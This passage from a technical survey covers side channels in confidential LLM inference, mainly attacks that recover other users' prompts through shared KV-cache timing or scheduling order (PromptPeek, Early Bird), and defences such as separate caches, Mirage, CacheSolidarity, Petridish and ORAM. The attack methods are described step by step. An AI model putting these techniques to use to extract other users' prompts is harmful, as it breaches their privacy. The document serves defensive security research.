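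The attack also failed on a production setup that combined the vLLM serving engine with LMCache, which moves parts of the KV cache to main memory. Song and colleagues tried four configurations, including one with 48 requests at a time. The attack's score for distinguishing activity from idleness stayed between 0.495 and 0.497, where 0.5 is chance. The setup wrote to main memory in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, with little traffic in between.

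Bursts plausibly explain the failure, but this isn't proven because the successful attacks on language models ran on different machines. In a separate experiment with artificial traffic, the researchers found no leak below about 2 GB per second on average, and steadier traffic leaked more. The threshold probably varies between machines, since some real models leaked at lower rates. Host memory also had to be busy for the attacker to infer lengths or refusals, though the attacker could create that load.

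Confidential mode might weaken the signal further, because confidential GPUs normally transfer data through bounce buffers, and such transfers produced no signal in the researchers' tests without confidential mode. The newer direct connection removes these buffers, so it could bring the leak back. Restrictions on the victim's GPU wouldn't stop the attacker from timing reads on another GPU.

### Separate controllers and constant memory use

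Song and colleagues tested two defences. The first assigns tenants who don't trust each other to different memory controllers, which reduced the slowdown from hundreds of nanoseconds to almost nothing. But this defence limits how an operator can fill a server. Their two-processor server had six GPUs and could separate only two such tenants this way.

The second defence, footprint flattening, keeps the victim's memory use constant whatever it is doing. The researchers tested it against an attacker trying to tell small memory use from large, and let the attacker retrain with the defence on. Padding the victim's memory use to 256 MiB reduced the attacker's balanced accuracy from 0.96 to 0.47, which is chance level. The test didn't cover answer lengths, and to hide those the victim would presumably also have to keep up the extra traffic between answers. The researchers haven't measured how much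 either defence slows a real service.

### Scattering weights in GPU memory

None of these attacks reads the contents of GPU memory. If an attacker found a way to do so, confidential mode's access rules would no longer help, because the weights there are unencrypted. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that encrypting this memory would slow every access to the weights. NVIDIA does encrypt the traffic between the GPU and its external memory on at least one product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition.

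CloakLM makes a stolen copy of the memory harder to use. Serving engines normally store weights in long, continuous stretches and load the layers in order, so an attacker can easily reassemble them. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their pages across GPU memory, while keeping the virtual addresses the engine expects. It also fills the connection between CPU and GPU with meaningless traffic, which increased the time to copy 48 GB out of the GPU from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

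Jain and colleagues tested the CloakLM defence on L40S GPUs without a TEE. Their attacker had a raw copy of the memory, knew the model's architecture and could check guesses against a known answer. The attacker reassembled 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't reassemble even 64 MB in the same time when it was used. CloakLM added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte but didn't measurably slow the model's answers.

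CloakLM can't replace confidential mode, because it depends on a trustworthy host. A hostile host could look up where each page went. The attacker in the test put the pages in order by trial and error, and there may be better methods. An attacker can also match shuffled weights on an untrusted GPU to a public base model, and scattered pages may have the same weakness.

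## Leaks between users of the same serving engine

An attacker who can't run code on the victim's machine may still be able to send prompts to the same model. A TEE doesn't protect users of the same serving engine from one another, because the engine handles all their prompts inside the TEE. Attestation doesn't help either, because it only confirms that the approved engine is running, and that engine may have sharing between users built in. *Confidential Prompting* (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024) therefore lists malicious fellow users among the threats that standard confidential inference doesn't stop.

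The best-studied leak comes from reuse of the KV cache. A token's entries in this cache depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts have identical entries up to the first token where they differ. Many engines keep the entries after answering and reuse them for later prompts with the same opening, which is called prefix caching. The engine can then skip prefill for the shared part, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. If users share the cache, a fast first token on a new prompt suggests that someone else recently sent the same opening.

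Each cached token saves very little time. For a model with seven billion weights on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) calculate in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* that computing one token's entries takes at least 0.045 milliseconds, compared with 0.00035 milliseconds to load them from the cache. Long matches are much easier to detect. In *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, the blogger obormot (2026) measured a 619-token prompt on a rented RTX 3090 GPU running the vLLM engine. The first token took 120 milliseconds without a cached copy and 69 with one.

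### Guessing a prompt one token at a time

Suppose a victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and an attacker has already recovered "Imagine you are". If each word is one token, the next guesses might go like this:

| Attacker's prompt | Tokens matching the victim's | Last guess |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine you are a" | 3 | Wrong |
| "Imagine you are the" | 3 | Wrong |
| "Imagine you are an" | 4 | Right |
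| "Imagine you are an actor" | 4 | Wrong |
| "Imagine you are an IT" | 5 | Right |

The attacker can confirm each token before guessing the next. If each token in a six-token prompt has ten plausible options, the attacker needs at most 60 guesses, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take a million. Attackers use their own language model to try the most likely options first.

Some engines share only whole blocks of tokens, which makes guessing harder. vLLM's blocks hold 16 tokens by default, so ten options for each token would give 10¹⁶ combinations. But an attacker who knows a template that fills most of the block may have only a name or an illness left to guess. Song, Pang and colleagues cite InputSnatch, an attack that works on vLLM's blocks in this way.

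The attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, so repeating a wrong guess would produce a false match. Song, Pang and colleagues solved this by sending unrelated requests until the engine discarded the old entries, which took about five seconds on their server.

### PromptPeek and the order of answers

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented PromptPeek, an attack on the SGLang engine that uses the order of answers instead of their exact timing. SGLang gives priority to waiting requests that have more of their opening in the cache. A correct guess of the next token in another user's prompt matches one more cached token than the wrong guesses do, so the engine serves it first.

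To make the change of order visible, the attacker surrounds the guesses with identical filler requests, such as "Imagine you are %". The engine soon caches the filler, so each filler request matches as many cached tokens as a correct guess does. The engine then answers the correct guess among the filler requests and the wrong guesses after the filler.

The attacker needs an ordinary account and must know the tokenizer and the engine's scheduling rules. The victim model was Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, running on one A100 GPU, and the researchers don't mention a TEE. To measure the cost of the attack, they had a single victim send one prompt at a time:

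| Type of prompt | Whole prompt recovered | Guesses per prompt | User's input recovered, template known | Guesses per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 90% | 2,183 | 99.7% | 948 |
| Role descriptions | 78% | 1,502 | 99% | 1,234 |
| Fill-in templates | 31% | 4,843 | 94% | 3,115 |

These percentages count only complete recoveries. Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% for whole prompts, but that figure includes partial recoveries. Their request counts leave out the filler requests. The server handled up to 16 requests at once, so the attacker needed more than 16 filler requests before each round of guesses and more than 16 after it. With one guess per round, as in this test, filler requests outnumbered guesses by more than 30 to one. Sending several dozen guesses per round would bring the two numbers much closer together.

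More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, so a few rare words account for most of the guesses. The "Frank" in "Frankish Kingdom" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. Private details in a known template can take few guesses to recover. In one fitness prompt, 60 guesses revealed the user's gender, age, weight and height.

PromptPeek works best on a quiet server. The attacker recovered nearly entire prompts with up to 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second. With more users, new prompts pushed the victim's out of GPU memory before the attacker had finished. On a large service, the attacker must also reach the server that holds the victim's entries. Wu and colleagues didn't test the attack on a public cloud.

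### Early Bird and the timing of answers

The Early Bird attack by Song, Pang and colleagues measures time to the first token, so it doesn't depend on how the engine orders requests. It targeted a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer places before every user's message. The attacker used the chatbot to get those instructions cached, then sent guesses directly to the chatbot's engine. The tests used SGLang on a server with two A100 GPUs, reached over a local network. The paper doesn't mention a TEE.

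With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a single measurement detected 88% of one-token matches but gave false alarms for 10% of misses. Ten measurements raised detection to 99% and cut false alarms to 0.3%, but each guess then took 20 requests because the attacker also timed ten deliberate misses for comparison. Recovering one token took an average of 5.57 guesses, or about 111 requests.

The researchers report 89% accuracy in recovering tokens, but they recovered only short openings of most prompts. They tested 200 system prompts, and the 100 longest recoveries averaged fewer than 12 tokens. The longest was 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests. The attack stopped if 80 guesses failed at one position, so it was limited mainly by the model that proposed the guesses, even though the researchers had trained that model on similar prompts.

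Timing attacks also work much better against some servers than others. In *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), an Early Bird attacker tried to identify one hidden token among 467 candidates. It succeeded 92.4% of the time on a model with 14 billion weights but only 6.2% on one with 1.8 billion, where a cache hit saves less time. OptiLeak, a newer attack that uses the order of answers, recovered 68% to 82% of tokens whatever the model's size. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing difference also shrinks on faster GPUs and nearly disappears under heavy load, when waiting in the queue takes longer than the computation.

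Some services also use a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question has a similar meaning. This leak is easier to detect because a stored answer takes milliseconds, while a new one can take seconds. Song, Pang and colleagues used this difference to test whether someone had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. With five requests, they detected 95.4% of such questions, but they also got a false alarm in 15.2% of cases where the question was about the same person with a different illness.

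### Commercial services

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent a long random prompt from one account, then one with the same opening from another account, and checked whether the answer came back faster than usual. They found caching at eight providers, and seven of those shared a cache between unrelated customers for at least one model. OpenAI did so for a model that turns text into vectors, but it shared the cache for its GPT-4o mini chat model only within an organisation, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 Haiku. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers showed that the leak existed but didn't try to recover anyone's prompts.

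Pennas and colleagues list how providers separated their caches as of 2026. OpenAI does so by organisation, Anthropic by workspace (a subdivision of an organisation), and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by subscription. vLLM still shares one cache among all users by default, so a company that runs it in its own TEE has to turn on separation itself.

Separation by organisation doesn't protect an application's users from each other if the developer sends everyone's requests through one account. Song, Pang and colleagues built such an application to summarise documents using DeepSeek's commercial service. An attacker with a list of 200 long documents could detect, with 89% accuracy and a 5% false-alarm rate, which ones another user had uploaded. The attacker already had the documents, but knowing that a law firm is studying a particular contract could reveal a planned merger.

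### What the defences cost

The most reliable defence gives each user a separate cache. The engine includes a user-specific value when it looks up a prompt's opening, so one user's prompt never matches another's. Yan and Zhang tested three attacks against this defence, and none succeeded more than 1% of the time.

Giving each user a separate cache slows the server more when different users' prompts overlap more. If people mostly repeat their own openings, the slowdown is almost zero. With prompts from 500 simulated users, Yan and Zhang found that separate caches increased the median time to the first token by 44% to 46% on the 14-billion-weight model. On Llama 3 with eight billion weights, a server with separate caches reached its limit at about 14 requests per second, while one with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many.

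Separate caches also use more memory. In the seven-billion-weight model that Song, Pang and colleagues used for their calculation, each token takes 512 KiB of cache. One shared copy of a 1,000-token system prompt would need about 0.5 GB, but separate copies for 100 users would need about 50 GB, more than half the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

Selective sharing is meant to avoid most of this overhead. The SafeKV system uses fixed rules and a small language model to find private text, and shares only the rest. It can miss indirect clues, such as "I work in the only bakery in the city". In Pennas and colleagues' tests, it protected about 97% of prompts, but the checking model used 2.6 GB of GPU memory and needed about two seconds for harder cases. They had to rebuild SafeKV from its published description, so the original may perform better.

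CacheSolidarity, the system built by Pennas and colleagues, does not analyze the meaning of prompts. When a second user reuses part of someone else's cached prompt, the engine marks the point where the two prompts diverge and stops other users from reusing anything beyond it. This leaves an attacker roughly one guess. The system protected 96% of prompts, and the first token arrived up to 30% sooner than with separate caches. In the unprotected prompts, the secret was in the first block or the attacker guessed it on the first try. Pennas and colleagues recommend completely separate caches for anyone who can't accept those exceptions.

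Larger blocks reduce the leak but don't stop it. When Song, Pang and colleagues raised the smallest shareable unit from one token to four, the share of tokens recovered fell from 91.5% to 49%, and the average number of requests per token attempted rose from 215 to 471. The loss of speed should be small, because a four-token unit forces the engine to recompute at most three matching tokens per prompt.

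An operator can also delay fast answers so that they take as long as cache misses. Doing this for every sensitive request removes the speed advantage of caching. In Yan and Zhang's test on Llama 3, it raised the time to the first token from about 150 milliseconds to 417. Their system, Mirage, instead counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening. It answers the first at normal speed and delays the answers to later ones, while the GPU keeps using the shared cache for other work.

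Mirage reduced the success of all three attacks to 0.4% or less. An ordinary first visit still took 150 milliseconds, compared with 418 during an attack. Tracking 10,000 sensitive openings takes about 35 MiB of ordinary memory and no GPU memory. But Mirage keeps a separate count for each verified account, so an attacker with many accounts could probably make an undelayed guess with each.

### Petridish

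Petridish, a system built by Li and colleagues, gives each user an isolated process inside one confidential virtual machine. It aims to hide prompts from the model's provider and from other users, and to hide the weights from users. A shared service process runs most of the decode phase, so users don't each need their own running copy of the full model.

1. The user's process runs prefill on the prompt and keeps the resulting KV cache private.
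2. For each new token, the service process sends the user's process a query, a vector that determines how much each earlier token matters.
3. The user's process returns a weighted average of the values stored for the prompt.
4. The service process computes the same kind of average for the answer so far and combines the two.

The last three steps repeat in every layer. If the prompt's average is *a*₁ with total weight *s*₁, and the answer's average is *a*₂ with total weight *s*₂, the combined result is:

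*a* = (*s*₁*a*₁ + *s*₂*a*₂) ÷ (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

This equals the average over all the tokens together, so splitting the work doesn't change the model's answers.

The users' processes need the weights for prefill, so they share one read-only copy in GPU memory. Petridish blocks these processes from the network so that a user can't send the weights out. A separate controller takes each answer from the service process and delivers it.

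All parties have to trust this controller and the operating system, but they can inspect the code of both and check it through attestation. The hardware still keeps the host out, but the operating system has to keep users apart, so a serious bug in it could expose both prompts and weights. The processes also share a processor and a GPU, so separating their memory doesn't remove hardware side channels.

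Petridish doesn't hide answers from the provider. Li and colleagues cite evidence that attackers rarely reconstruct real prompts from answers. But Gao and colleagues could usually infer a prompt's private content from the answer alone, so hiding only the prompt may protect less than it seems to.

Li and colleagues tested Petridish with up to 32 users on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, with AMD SEV-SNP and the GPU's confidential mode turned on. Responses were up to five times faster than when each user had a separate copy of the model. Separate copies also fill the GPU's memory quickly, since an 80 GB GPU has room for only three copies of a 13-billion-weight model.

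Petridish was still much slower than an ordinary shared engine. The processes exchanged data through the CPU's memory, which meant encrypting and decrypting every transfer to and from the GPU. Turning off the GPU's confidential mode cut the total time to about a third. A service that only needs to protect its users from one another can give them separate caches with much less overhead, but Petridish also hides users' prompts from the provider.

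## Hiding memory access patterns and separating tenants

Separate KV caches stop an engine's users from inferring each other's prompts from response times, but a hostile host can still see which memory the engine accesses, and another tenant may detect some of those accesses through shared hardware. Developers can rewrite the software so that its memory accesses don't depend on the text it processes. Operators can also keep tenants on separate hardware, but customers have to trust the host to do so.

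### One table lookup in three versions

Suppose a model running on a CPU has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Its embedding table has a 4 KiB row for each token, or 500 MiB in total. A direct lookup reads one row, and the row's address reveals the token.

The simplest data-oblivious version reads every row in order and keeps only the one it needs. It can't use an ordinary "if" to pick out that row, because the choice would then be visible in the program's behaviour. Instead, it computes a number *f* for each row, which is 1 for the wanted row and 0 for all others, and adds up the products:

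*result* = *f*₁*row*₁ + *f*₂*row*₂ + *f*₃*row*₃ + …

The program performs the same steps for every token. At a memory speed of 200 GB per second, one scan takes about 2.6 milliseconds, so a 256-token prompt takes two-thirds of a second.

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) reads far fewer rows but keeps moving them around. Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, describe a version called Path ORAM, which stores the rows in a binary tree. Each node of the tree is a bucket with room for four rows. Every row belongs to a randomly chosen leaf and sits somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf, or in a small temporary store called the stash. A lookup works as follows:

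1. The program finds the row's leaf in a list called the position map.
2. It reads every bucket on the path to that leaf.
3. It takes out the row and assigns it a new random leaf.
4. It writes the path back, moving rows as far down as their leaves allow and keeping any leftovers in the stash.

An observer sees the program read a random path each time, even if the user repeats a word. A tree with 131,072 leaves has 18 levels, and each path holds 72 rows. The position map is also a table, and reading one of its entries directly would reveal the token. The program therefore stores the map in a smaller tree with a smaller map of its own, and so on until the last map is short enough to scan in full.

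Square-root ORAM instead shuffles the whole table into a secret order and adds dummy rows. Each lookup scans the stash and then reads one row from the table. If the wanted row is already in the stash, the program reads an unused dummy, so it never reads the same place twice. The stash size and the number of dummies are each about the square root of the table's size, here 358 rows. After 358 lookups, the program has to reshuffle everything, which takes about 10 million compare-and-swap steps with a standard data-oblivious sorting method.

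| Method | Rows touched in one lookup | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | None |
| Full scan | 128,000 | None |
| Path ORAM | 72 read and 72 written back | Searching the position map |
| Square-root ORAM | 1 in the table, up to 358 in the stash | Reshuffling after every 358 lookups |

No current TEE has ORAM built into its hardware, so the program has to implement it in software. Hornetz and colleagues note that the messaging app Signal already uses data-oblivious tables to find which of a user's contacts have accounts.

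### Protecting the tokenizer

Hornetz and colleagues stored Llama 3.2's vocabulary in a data-oblivious map to defend against their own attack, TDXRay. Lookups took 52 to 369 times as long as in a standard map, but still only microseconds per token. They benchmarked the prototype on an Intel i9-12900K desktop processor, without a TEE.

The map needs entries of equal size, and the longest token takes 128 bytes. A limit of 32 bytes would remove 3,976 tokens from the vocabulary, but these make up 0.0018% of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia text. With a limit of 8 bytes, the share rises to 10%. The tokenizer would have to split the removed tokens into shorter ones.

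Hornetz and colleagues consider the slowdown acceptable, at least for short prompts, but *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the same approach impractical. Much of the disagreement is about prompt length. Lee and colleagues counted about 15.5 lookups per token in Llama 3.1's tokenizer, because it tries many combinations of fragments. At 5 microseconds per lookup, a 20-token question needs less than 2 milliseconds, while a 10,000-token document needs about 0.8 seconds, twice as long as prefill would take on the GPU they tested.

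Lee and colleagues also tested a faster tree-based ORAM, which made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower and roughly tripled the average time to the first token. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU, where the host can't follow its memory accesses, made it 632 times slower because GPUs handle long chains of dependent decisions badly.

Their own prototype, OTRO, uses square-root ORAM and avoids most of the delay from reshuffling. The tokenizer's tables never change while the server runs, so OTRO can keep several copies in different secret orders. When one copy needs reshuffling, another takes over. OTRO also enlarges the stash so that, with Llama 3.1 8B, each copy handles 16,000 lookups before it needs reshuffling. That model needs 29 copies, which take about 1.6 GB of extra memory. OTRO also cuts long prompts into pieces, so the CPU can tokenize one piece while the GPU processes the previous one.

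Lee and colleagues tested OTRO in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For prompts of 2,000 words, the first token took about twice as long as on an unprotected server. For prompts of 100,000 words, three of the four models were 2% to 4% faster with OTRO. This comparison understates ORAM's overhead, because the unprotected server tokenized the whole prompt before the GPU started and could also have saved time by working in pieces. The fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, processed prompts too quickly for the reshuffling to keep up, so its first token took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long for prompts of more than 16,000 words.

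Answers are easier to protect, because the engine converts only one token to text every few tens of milliseconds. A tree-based ORAM changed the time between tokens by less than 1%.

OTRO doesn't hide a prompt's length, which can help an attacker identify the prompt. Lee and colleagues considered an attacker who knows that a prompt is one of 20,000 in a public collection. The prompt's length in bytes narrows these to about 46 candidates on average, and the exact number of lookups narrows them further to about three. OTRO therefore adds dummy lookups until the total is a multiple of 1,600, which brings the number of candidates back to about 46. Real prompts come from a much larger set, so length alone would rarely identify one. An attacker who watches the branch predictor instead of memory might learn more, because OTRO still has one comparison that branches on secret data.

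A service could also leave tokenization to the user. Umar and colleagues assume that the user's device converts text to tokens and back, which is possible because most tokenizers are public. TDXRay would then have no tokenizer to observe on the server. However, any part of the service that needs the text, such as a content filter, would have to convert the tokens back or run on the user's device.

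### Protecting the embedding table

Tokenizing on the user's device still leaves the embedding lookup on the server. Umar and colleagues first demonstrated that this lookup leaks from an SGX enclave on an Intel Ice Lake server processor. Their attacker ran on a different core and used the shared last-level cache to identify which row the victim looked up. The table had only 256 rows, and the researchers averaged ten measurements. They also used the table's physical addresses, which a hostile operating system would know but an ordinary tenant wouldn't.

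They then built SecEmb, a prototype that protects embeddings in several ways, and tested it with GPT-2 medium. This model has 355 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It ran in an SGX enclave on a 28-core Xeon Gold 6348 processor, with one 256-token prompt at a time:

| Embedding method | Prefill | Each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup, unprotected | 184 ms | 37.2 ms |
| Full scan | 535 ms | 57.1 ms |
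| Path ORAM | 3,356 ms | 51.5 ms |
| Circuit ORAM | 251 ms | 38.6 ms |
| Computed embedding | 190 ms | 38.9 ms |

Circuit ORAM is a variant of Path ORAM that reads more of the tree but needs a much smaller stash, which makes it faster in software. ORAM made the embedding step about 200 times slower for a prompt of this length, but prefill as a whole took only 37% longer with Circuit ORAM, because the embedding lookup is normally a very small part of the work.

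The last method in the table, deep hash embedding, has no lookup at all. It calculates each vector from the token number:

1. About 2,000 simple formulas each turn the token number into another number.
2. The program scales these numbers to lie between −1 and 1.
3. Four small network layers turn them into the embedding vector.

The program reads the same weights for every token, so its access pattern reveals nothing about the token. But the calculated vectors differ from those in the original table, so Umar and colleagues had to retrain the whole model to use them. The retrained model predicted text slightly less well, with a perplexity of 15.0 instead of 14.6 (lower is better). A scan or ORAM returns the original row exactly, so either works with an existing model.

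For larger models, a scan is more practical during decode than during prefill. In Llama 3.1 8B, the embedding table takes up about 1 GB of the roughly 16 GB of weights. A CPU already reads nearly all the weights for each new token, so a scan would add roughly 6% to the data it reads. During prefill, the processor can reuse the weights across many tokens, but SecEmb scans the table separately for each one. A server with a confidential GPU can avoid the problem by keeping the table on the GPU.

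### Activation functions and skipped weights

Activation functions usually need only small changes to become data-oblivious. A ReLU implementation leaks information if it branches on whether a number is negative, so a data-oblivious version uses a single instruction that returns the larger of zero and the number. For exponentials, a program can calculate both the normal result and the overflow result, then select one with an instruction that doesn't branch.

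Umar and colleagues wrote a ReLU of this kind for SecEmb. They also protected the step that picks the most likely next token by scanning all the scores and keeping the highest without branching. This added less than 0.4% to the total time.

Developers have to check the compiled program, not just their source code. Spielman and colleagues point out that a compiler can add branches to code that has none, or remove them from code that does. Even a program with no branches may leak information through timing, because some processors take longer to calculate with certain numbers, such as those extremely close to zero.

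Engines that skip inactive neurons are harder to fix without losing the benefit of skipping. Reading every weight stops the SparSEEty attack but can double inference time. Jo and colleagues suggest two other defences. First, an operator could shuffle the neurons' positions in the model file and encrypt the file, so the host can't tell which page belongs to which neuron. But the positions stay the same between requests, so an attacker who can send prompts could learn them again. The second defence is ORAM, which moves the weights after each use.

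ORAM would probably remove the advantage of skipping inactive neurons. In a layer with 16,384 neurons, of which 1.5% are active (the lowest average that Jo and colleagues found), the engine needs about 240 rows of weights. With Path ORAM and four rows per bucket, each lookup reads 60 rows and writes 60 back, so the engine would read more than 14,000 rows and write as many. Reading the entire layer takes 16,384 reads and no writes.

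Mixture-of-experts models have the same problem on a larger scale. DeepSeek-V2 Lite uses six of 64 experts per token in each expert layer, so reading every expert to hide which ones were chosen would mean reading nearly 11 times as many expert weights. Keeping all the experts on a confidential GPU seems more practical.

### Keeping tenants on separate hardware

Cache partitioning gives each tenant its own part of the last-level cache. Many Intel and AMD server chips let the host do this by reserving some of the slots in every cache set. Prime+Probe depends on pushing out the victim's data, which a neighbour can then no longer do. The typical cloud processor in the Google Cloud Run attack has a 38.5 MB cache with 57,344 sets, or 11 slots per set. At most 11 tenants could each have their own slot in every set, and each would get only 3.5 MB.

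Partitioning the cache may not be enough on such a processor, because that attack removed the victim's data by filling the directory that tracks the cores' private caches. The operator would have to partition this directory too. Hosts can also separate tenants by giving them physical pages whose addresses map to different cache sets.

Giving tenants different cores stops attacks through a core's own caches, buffers and hardware threads. Clouds commonly avoid running two tenants on one core at the same time, but tenants may still take turns on it. The operator therefore has to clear the core's buffers at each switch or reserve the core permanently for one tenant. Neither measure protects the last-level cache or main memory, although some servers can also give tenants separate memory controllers.

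If one customer has the whole machine, no other customer shares any of these parts. The major cloud providers sell dedicated machines, but the customer pays for any idle capacity. A model that already fills all the GPUs in a server may leave little capacity idle, so the extra cost can be small.

| Measure | Protects against a neighbouring tenant | Protects against a hostile host | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
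| Cache partitioning | In the partitioned cache only | No | Available in many server chips |
| Separate cores | In the core's caches and buffers | No | Common, but often not permanent |
| Dedicated machine | Yes | No | On sale |

A hostile host can ignore any of these measures, since it decides how to divide the cache and where each virtual machine runs. Attestation offers little help, because an AMD attestation report shows whether hardware threads are on but not which other virtual machines share the server. AMD acknowledges that a malicious hypervisor can even use the partitioning features to measure a virtual machine's activity. None of these measures separates users of the same engine.

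### Restricting what the host can observe

Hornetz and colleagues propose two hardware changes to make TDX virtual machines harder to observe. Neither exists in current processors.

The first would limit page blocking, which a customer currently can't turn off. A new setting could fix chosen pages in place until the virtual machine shuts down. The host couldn't then swap those pages out or move the running machine to another server, but many AI services could do without these features. The setting would stop SparSEEty as published and remove the page faults that TDXRay uses to time its cache measurements. The host could still try to use MWAIT-Probe for timing, which doesn't need page faults.

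Intel has known about this risk for some time. In a security review of TDX, Google (2023) listed blocked private pages as a possible way to observe memory accesses.

The second proposal changes how the cache labels its data. Load+Probe and TSX-Probe work because the cache can't hold the same memory line under two encryption keys at once. If the labels included the key's ID, the cache could hold both versions. Or the processor could refuse reads under a second key, or make them all equally slow. Either change would stop both methods. Prime+Probe would still work, because the victim's data would still compete with other data for cache space.

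Intel may not make such changes soon, since it leaves defending against side channels to software. *T-time attack analysis* reports that Intel answered a report about T-Time, another host-side timing attack on TDX, with "no further actions required". The maintainers of the affected software libraries fixed their own code instead. On older AMD servers, data-oblivious software also needs protection against the ciphertext side channel.

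### Notifying the victim of interruptions

A TEE could also respond each time the host interrupts it. Intel's AEX-Notify does this for SGX enclaves on recent processors, but only if the developer turns it on. Its trusted routine loads the pages that the next instruction needs and checks that the host hasn't blocked them. It also sometimes adds a delay, at random, so that the host can't predict when the routine ends.

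Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025), in *AEX-NStep*, showed that a host can still count instructions approximately if hardware threads are on. The host runs its own code on the core's other thread and uses the performance counters to tell whether an interrupt hit the trusted routine or the enclave's own code. It turns off the core's caches to slow the enclave down. In one test, the host stopped the enclave after exactly one instruction 45% of the time. By averaging over repeated runs, it could attack a routine that compares two stretches of memory. A second technique times the interrupts so that a longer branch of code produces a different number of them in a single run, and the researchers used it to recover a signing key. They conclude that AEX-Notify isn't suitable for machines that use hardware threads.

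AEX-Notify also doesn't hide which pages an enclave uses. *TLBlur*, by Vanoverloop, Sánchez and colleagues, presents a prototype that hides this on existing SGX processors. A modified compiler makes the program track its recently used pages. After each interruption, the enclave accesses all of them again, so the processor already has their locations and the host sees no separate fault when the program uses one. The host learns only that the program may have used any page in the group. Tokenizers would probably be hard to protect this way, because rare words use pages that haven't been accessed recently.

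TDX has no equivalent of AEX-Notify, though *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* proposes one called TDExit-Notify. TDX does have a simpler warning, a special exception sent to a virtual machine if the host causes too many faults, but Linux turns it off. Shutemov (2023), in *x86/tdx*, disabled it because it could arrive at any moment, including while the kernel was running code that can't safely handle an exception. Phoronix's *Intel TDX With Linux 6.3 Updated To Avoid "Total Insanity" Scenario* quotes the developers as saying that handling such exceptions would come close to "total insanity", so they wanted to ensure that the host could never trigger them. A future version would therefore have to let the virtual machine choose when to receive the warning.

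Intel's existing protection against single-stepping is partial and can backfire. Once Rauscher and colleagues could predict its behaviour, they single-stepped TDX virtual machines with more than 99.99% accuracy, higher than without the protection.

### Detecting an attack from its slowdown

Hornetz and colleagues also propose a monitor inside the virtual machine that compares the machine's performance with a normal baseline. Newer TEEs give the virtual machine its own performance counters, so the monitor doesn't have to rely on the host's figures. Researchers have built detectors for SGX enclaves that look for unusual rates of interruptions, but Spielman and colleagues warn that these can raise false alarms.

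SparSEEty would be hard to detect this way. With 100 monitored neurons, it caused 82 page faults per token on Gemma-7b, compared with 12,320 when it monitored the whole first layer. The virtual machine can't count these faults, because TDX reports them to the host. It can only measure the lost time, which was 3.7% to 7.2% in Jo and colleagues' tests. A busy neighbour or a small change in processor speed could plausibly cause a similar delay.

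A monitor could average over many tokens to detect such a small change. Suppose the time per token has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean. To detect a 3.7% slowdown with reasonable confidence (three standard errors), the monitor would need about 66 tokens, and by then the host may have recorded a short prompt and its answer. The host could also slow the virtual machine slightly from the start, so that the baseline already includes the delay.

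Detection should work better against TDXRay's preparation. The six-hour search for the vocabulary made the victim roughly ten times slower. A service could notice this and restart, forcing the attacker to start over. But the researchers' proposed shortcut of about 120 prompts would give a monitor much less time to react before the host starts reading other people's prompts.

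## What confidential inference costs in speed

A TEE slows a model down even without defences against side channels. Published losses in throughput (tokens produced per second) range from almost nothing to 88%. The loss depends mostly on how much data moves between the CPU and the GPU, and on how the serving engine organises the transfers.

### Models that run on a CPU

On a CPU, confidential inference is slower mainly because memory encryption adds a small delay to every access to main memory. Switching from the TEE to the host, for instance to read a file, also takes time, but inference rarely needs to do this once the weights are in memory.

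How much encryption slows a program depends on how often the program waits for memory. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a small matrix calculation ran 0.77% slower under AMD's SEV-SNP. Language models read far more data than this. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on Intel Emerald Rapids server processors, with hardware and support from Intel. On a single processor, throughput fell by 4.8% to 6.2% in SGX and by 5.5% to 10.7% in TDX, which they summarise as under 10%. An ordinary virtual machine lost 1.8% to 5.4%, so part of the TDX loss comes from virtualisation.

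Losses were much larger when a model used two processors. TDX lost 12% to 24%, and SGX's overhead reached 230%. Encrypting the traffic between the processors takes time, and the software for both TEEs was poor at keeping data next to the processor that needed it. This affects large models most because they may not fit in one processor's memory, as was the case with the 70-billion-weight Llama 2.

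Larger batches reduce the loss because the engine can read each weight once and use it for several requests, which cuts encrypted memory traffic per token. With 16-bit weights, the loss under TDX fell from 7–10% to 4–7% as the batch grew to about 512 requests. Longer prompts also reduced the loss up to about 2,048 tokens, beyond which the KV cache outgrew the processor's caches and the loss rose again.

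### Where a confidential GPU loses time

Chrapek and colleagues also tested the smallest Llama 2 model on an H100 GPU rented from Azure, where confidential mode cost 4.4% to 7.5% of throughput. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured larger losses on a newer Blackwell GPU, the B300, in a TDX virtual machine. Serving throughput fell by 13% to 27%, although the GPU itself computed at almost exactly its normal speed:

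| Work on a B300 | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Share of normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 1,574 trillion operations/s | 1,570 trillion operations/s | 0.998 |
| Copying from CPU to GPU | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | 0.20 |
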